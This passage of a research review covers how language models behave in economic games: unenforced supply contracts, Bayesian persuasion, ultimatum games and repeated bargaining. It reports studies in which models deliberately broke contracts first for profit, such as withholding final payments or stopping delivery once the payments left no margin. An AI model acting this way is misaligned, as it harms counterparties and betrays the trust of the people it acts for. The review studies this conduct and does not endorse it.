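Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied contracts that nobody enforces in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. One model acted as a customer and another as a supplier, and they had up to 50 rounds to negotiate deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. If they did not agree, each kept what it had started with.

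The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, although about 15 percent of the contracts left somebody worse off than with no deal. Most of the harm occurred where prices and deliveries were very uncertain. In one such setting, only 3 of the 9 pairings of models reached contracts that on average benefited both sides. Models in both roles also sometimes accepted a final contract that was worse for them than a workable offer they had passed over. Suppliers did this in 14 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the model.

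The models could turn down a particular offer, but they rarely recognized when to refuse a deal altogether. In uncertain settings, a model may have misjudged what the contract was worth, so this doesn't show that the models would accept a clear but unfair offer.

Sajja and colleagues then had the models carry out prepared contracts with partners that followed fixed policies. One partner kept to the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing with it. The other never paid or delivered anything. The table gives the results for models acting as suppliers.

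| Supplier | Broke the contract first with the compliant customer | Profit with the compliant customer | Profit with the customer that never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 53.9 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 40.7 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 54.7 | 0 |
| Program that keeps its word | 3% | 49.0 | 0 |

The program occasionally broke a contract because bad luck made it impossible to fulfil. Two of the models earned more than the program by breaking contracts more often. In one case, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

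As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 percent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. By then, the supplier's threat to stop dealing could no longer deter it, so withholding the payment was a better response to the supplier's policy than keeping the contract. The chain store likewise had no reason to fight its last competitor.

The customer that never paid required the opposite reaction, stopping supply at once. GPT-5.6 Sol did so and lost nothing, while the other two kept spending money for a while. Tending to give a partner another chance loses money when the partner's policy can't change.

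The rate of contract violations fell sharply, to between 3 and 13 percent, when prompts told models not to break a contract first or said that the parties would deal with each other again, though profits usually fell too. The models therefore responded to the prospect of later dealings, at least when a prompt mentioned it. But the experiment didn't allow renegotiation, so it can't show whether refusing a contract would have led to a better one.

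### Receivers who commit in reply

In Bayesian persuasion, the committed policy is a rule for passing on information. Suppose a professor recommends students to an employer, and one student in three is strong. The professor gets 1 whenever the employer hires a student. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and gets 0 for hiring nobody.

The professor commits to recommending every strong student and a share x of the weak ones. If the employer follows the recommendations, the average payoffs per student are

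- professor: (1 + 2x)/3;
- employer: (1 − 2x)/3.

An honest professor sets x to 0, which gives the professor and the employer one third each. But the employer will follow the recommendations as long as x is at most one half. At one half, the professor gets two thirds and the employer gets nothing.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, point out that the employer can always ignore the recommendations. It would then hire nobody, because most students are weak, and both sides would get 0. This makes one-shot persuasion roughly an ultimatum game. At x = one half, refusing lowers the professor's payoff from two thirds to 0 and leaves the employer's at 0.

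The employer can therefore commit as well, for example to following recommendations only if x is 0. If the professor learns of this rule before choosing x, its best response is to be honest. Lin and colleagues conclude that the professor has two separate advantages, knowing more and proposing first, and that most of its power comes from the second. They suggest that both sides could announce policies simultaneously and revise them until neither side makes further changes.

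They tested this account on language models prompted to be rational and self-interested. Of five models, only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the known theoretical solutions well enough for the main test. They ran each configuration 12 times, and every run of o3 in the long-term versions below ended in agreement.

| Long-term game played by o3 | Final proposer's average payoff (maximum 0.67) | Average round of agreement |
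|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, same proposer throughout | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Persuasion, same proposer throughout | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Bargaining, alternating proposers | 0.40 | 2.17 |
| Persuasion, alternating proposers | 0.49 | 1.25 |

These figures provide a little direct evidence about whether rejection improves later offers. When one side always proposed, a few runs went past the first round, so the responder must have rejected at least one offer. The bargaining figure's standard deviation of 0.65 is consistent with three such runs out of twelve. The proposer still got almost everything in all of them.

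Taking turns helped the responder more because it could then make its own offer. In bargaining, 10 of the 12 runs ended close to an even split. The persuasion result is less clear because 0.49 is about halfway between an even split and the maximum.

Because the prompts specified rational, self-interested play, these results mainly show that o3 can work out what the theory recommends. They don't show how a model would behave if simply told to get a good deal for its user.

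### Ultimatum games and repeated negotiation

Many studies of language models use the one-shot ultimatum game. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) both prompt a model for the smallest share of 100 dollars it would accept. The 2025 study also assigns the model different personas, and the 2026 study requests only a number. Neither prompt mentions another game, so rejecting an offer cannot improve a later one.

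*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) offers models part of a pot of between 2 and 10 units, repeating each configuration 100 times. It records the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time. From this, it calculates α, the model's dislike of getting less than the other player. If the model is indifferent about accepting y out of a total T, then

α = y/(T − 2y).

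A threshold of 2 out of 10 implies an α of one third, and a threshold of 4 implies an α of 2. This calculation attributes every refusal to the model's preferences. On Akin's reading of payoffs, a model that refuses because it dislikes the split is playing its best response, so it isn't rejecting the offer to get a better one.

Emotional prompts can also shift the threshold for accepting an offer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected unfair offers more often after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do. According to the paper, this may reflect descriptions of human experiments in the models' training data. If so, a model may refuse a low offer because people do so in ultimatum games, without expecting the refusal to achieve anything.

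People appear willing to let a model reject offers for them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), they judged a rejection by a model acting on someone's behalf to be no less appropriate than a rejection by a person.

A model must face the same opponent more than once to learn whether refusing an offer improves its results. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash bargain as buyer and seller for 20 episodes, with the record of earlier episodes available. They tried every pairing of seven prompts, including ones that told a model to be cunning, to value fairness or to play tit for tat. For most pairings, a model's average payoff was about the same in the last five episodes as in the first five.

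The models could have influenced each other's later behavior, since a failed negotiation left both with nothing, but they seldom improved their results. The comparison doesn't isolate what happened after a rejection, so a buyer might have got better prices by refusing and then lost the gain in some other way.

Liu and colleagues added a second model that imitates the opponent's past behaviour. The negotiating model tries out several possible moves against this imitation before choosing one. This significantly raised payoffs over repeated play, but the negotiator is a more capable naive learner, because it treats the opponent's average behaviour as fixed.

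The theory behind the method has the same limitation. It guarantees low regret, but regret is calculated with the opponent's actual policies held fixed. Suppose a committer offers the skewed bargain but would switch permanently to full cooperation after one refusal. A responder that always accepts gets 2.25 per round and has no regret, because the committer never used any other policy. The calculation leaves out the 3 per round that the responder could have had by refusing once.

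A better test would put models in the place of the human responders in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment. If a model set a higher threshold only when proposers could see its record, it would be rejecting offers to get better ones later. To find out whether this worked, the experimenters would also have to compare the offers that followed rejections with those that followed acceptances.

None of these experiments tests a language model against a strategy that holds the two players' gains at a fixed ratio. Hilbe and colleagues' programs would be easy to reuse for this test. Experimenters could tell some models that the program never changes and others that it might, since only the second group would have a reason to refuse. They would also need to change the payoffs and the description of the game, because a current model was probably trained on text about extortion in the prisoner's dilemma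 and could repeat the published advice without working out what its opponent was doing.
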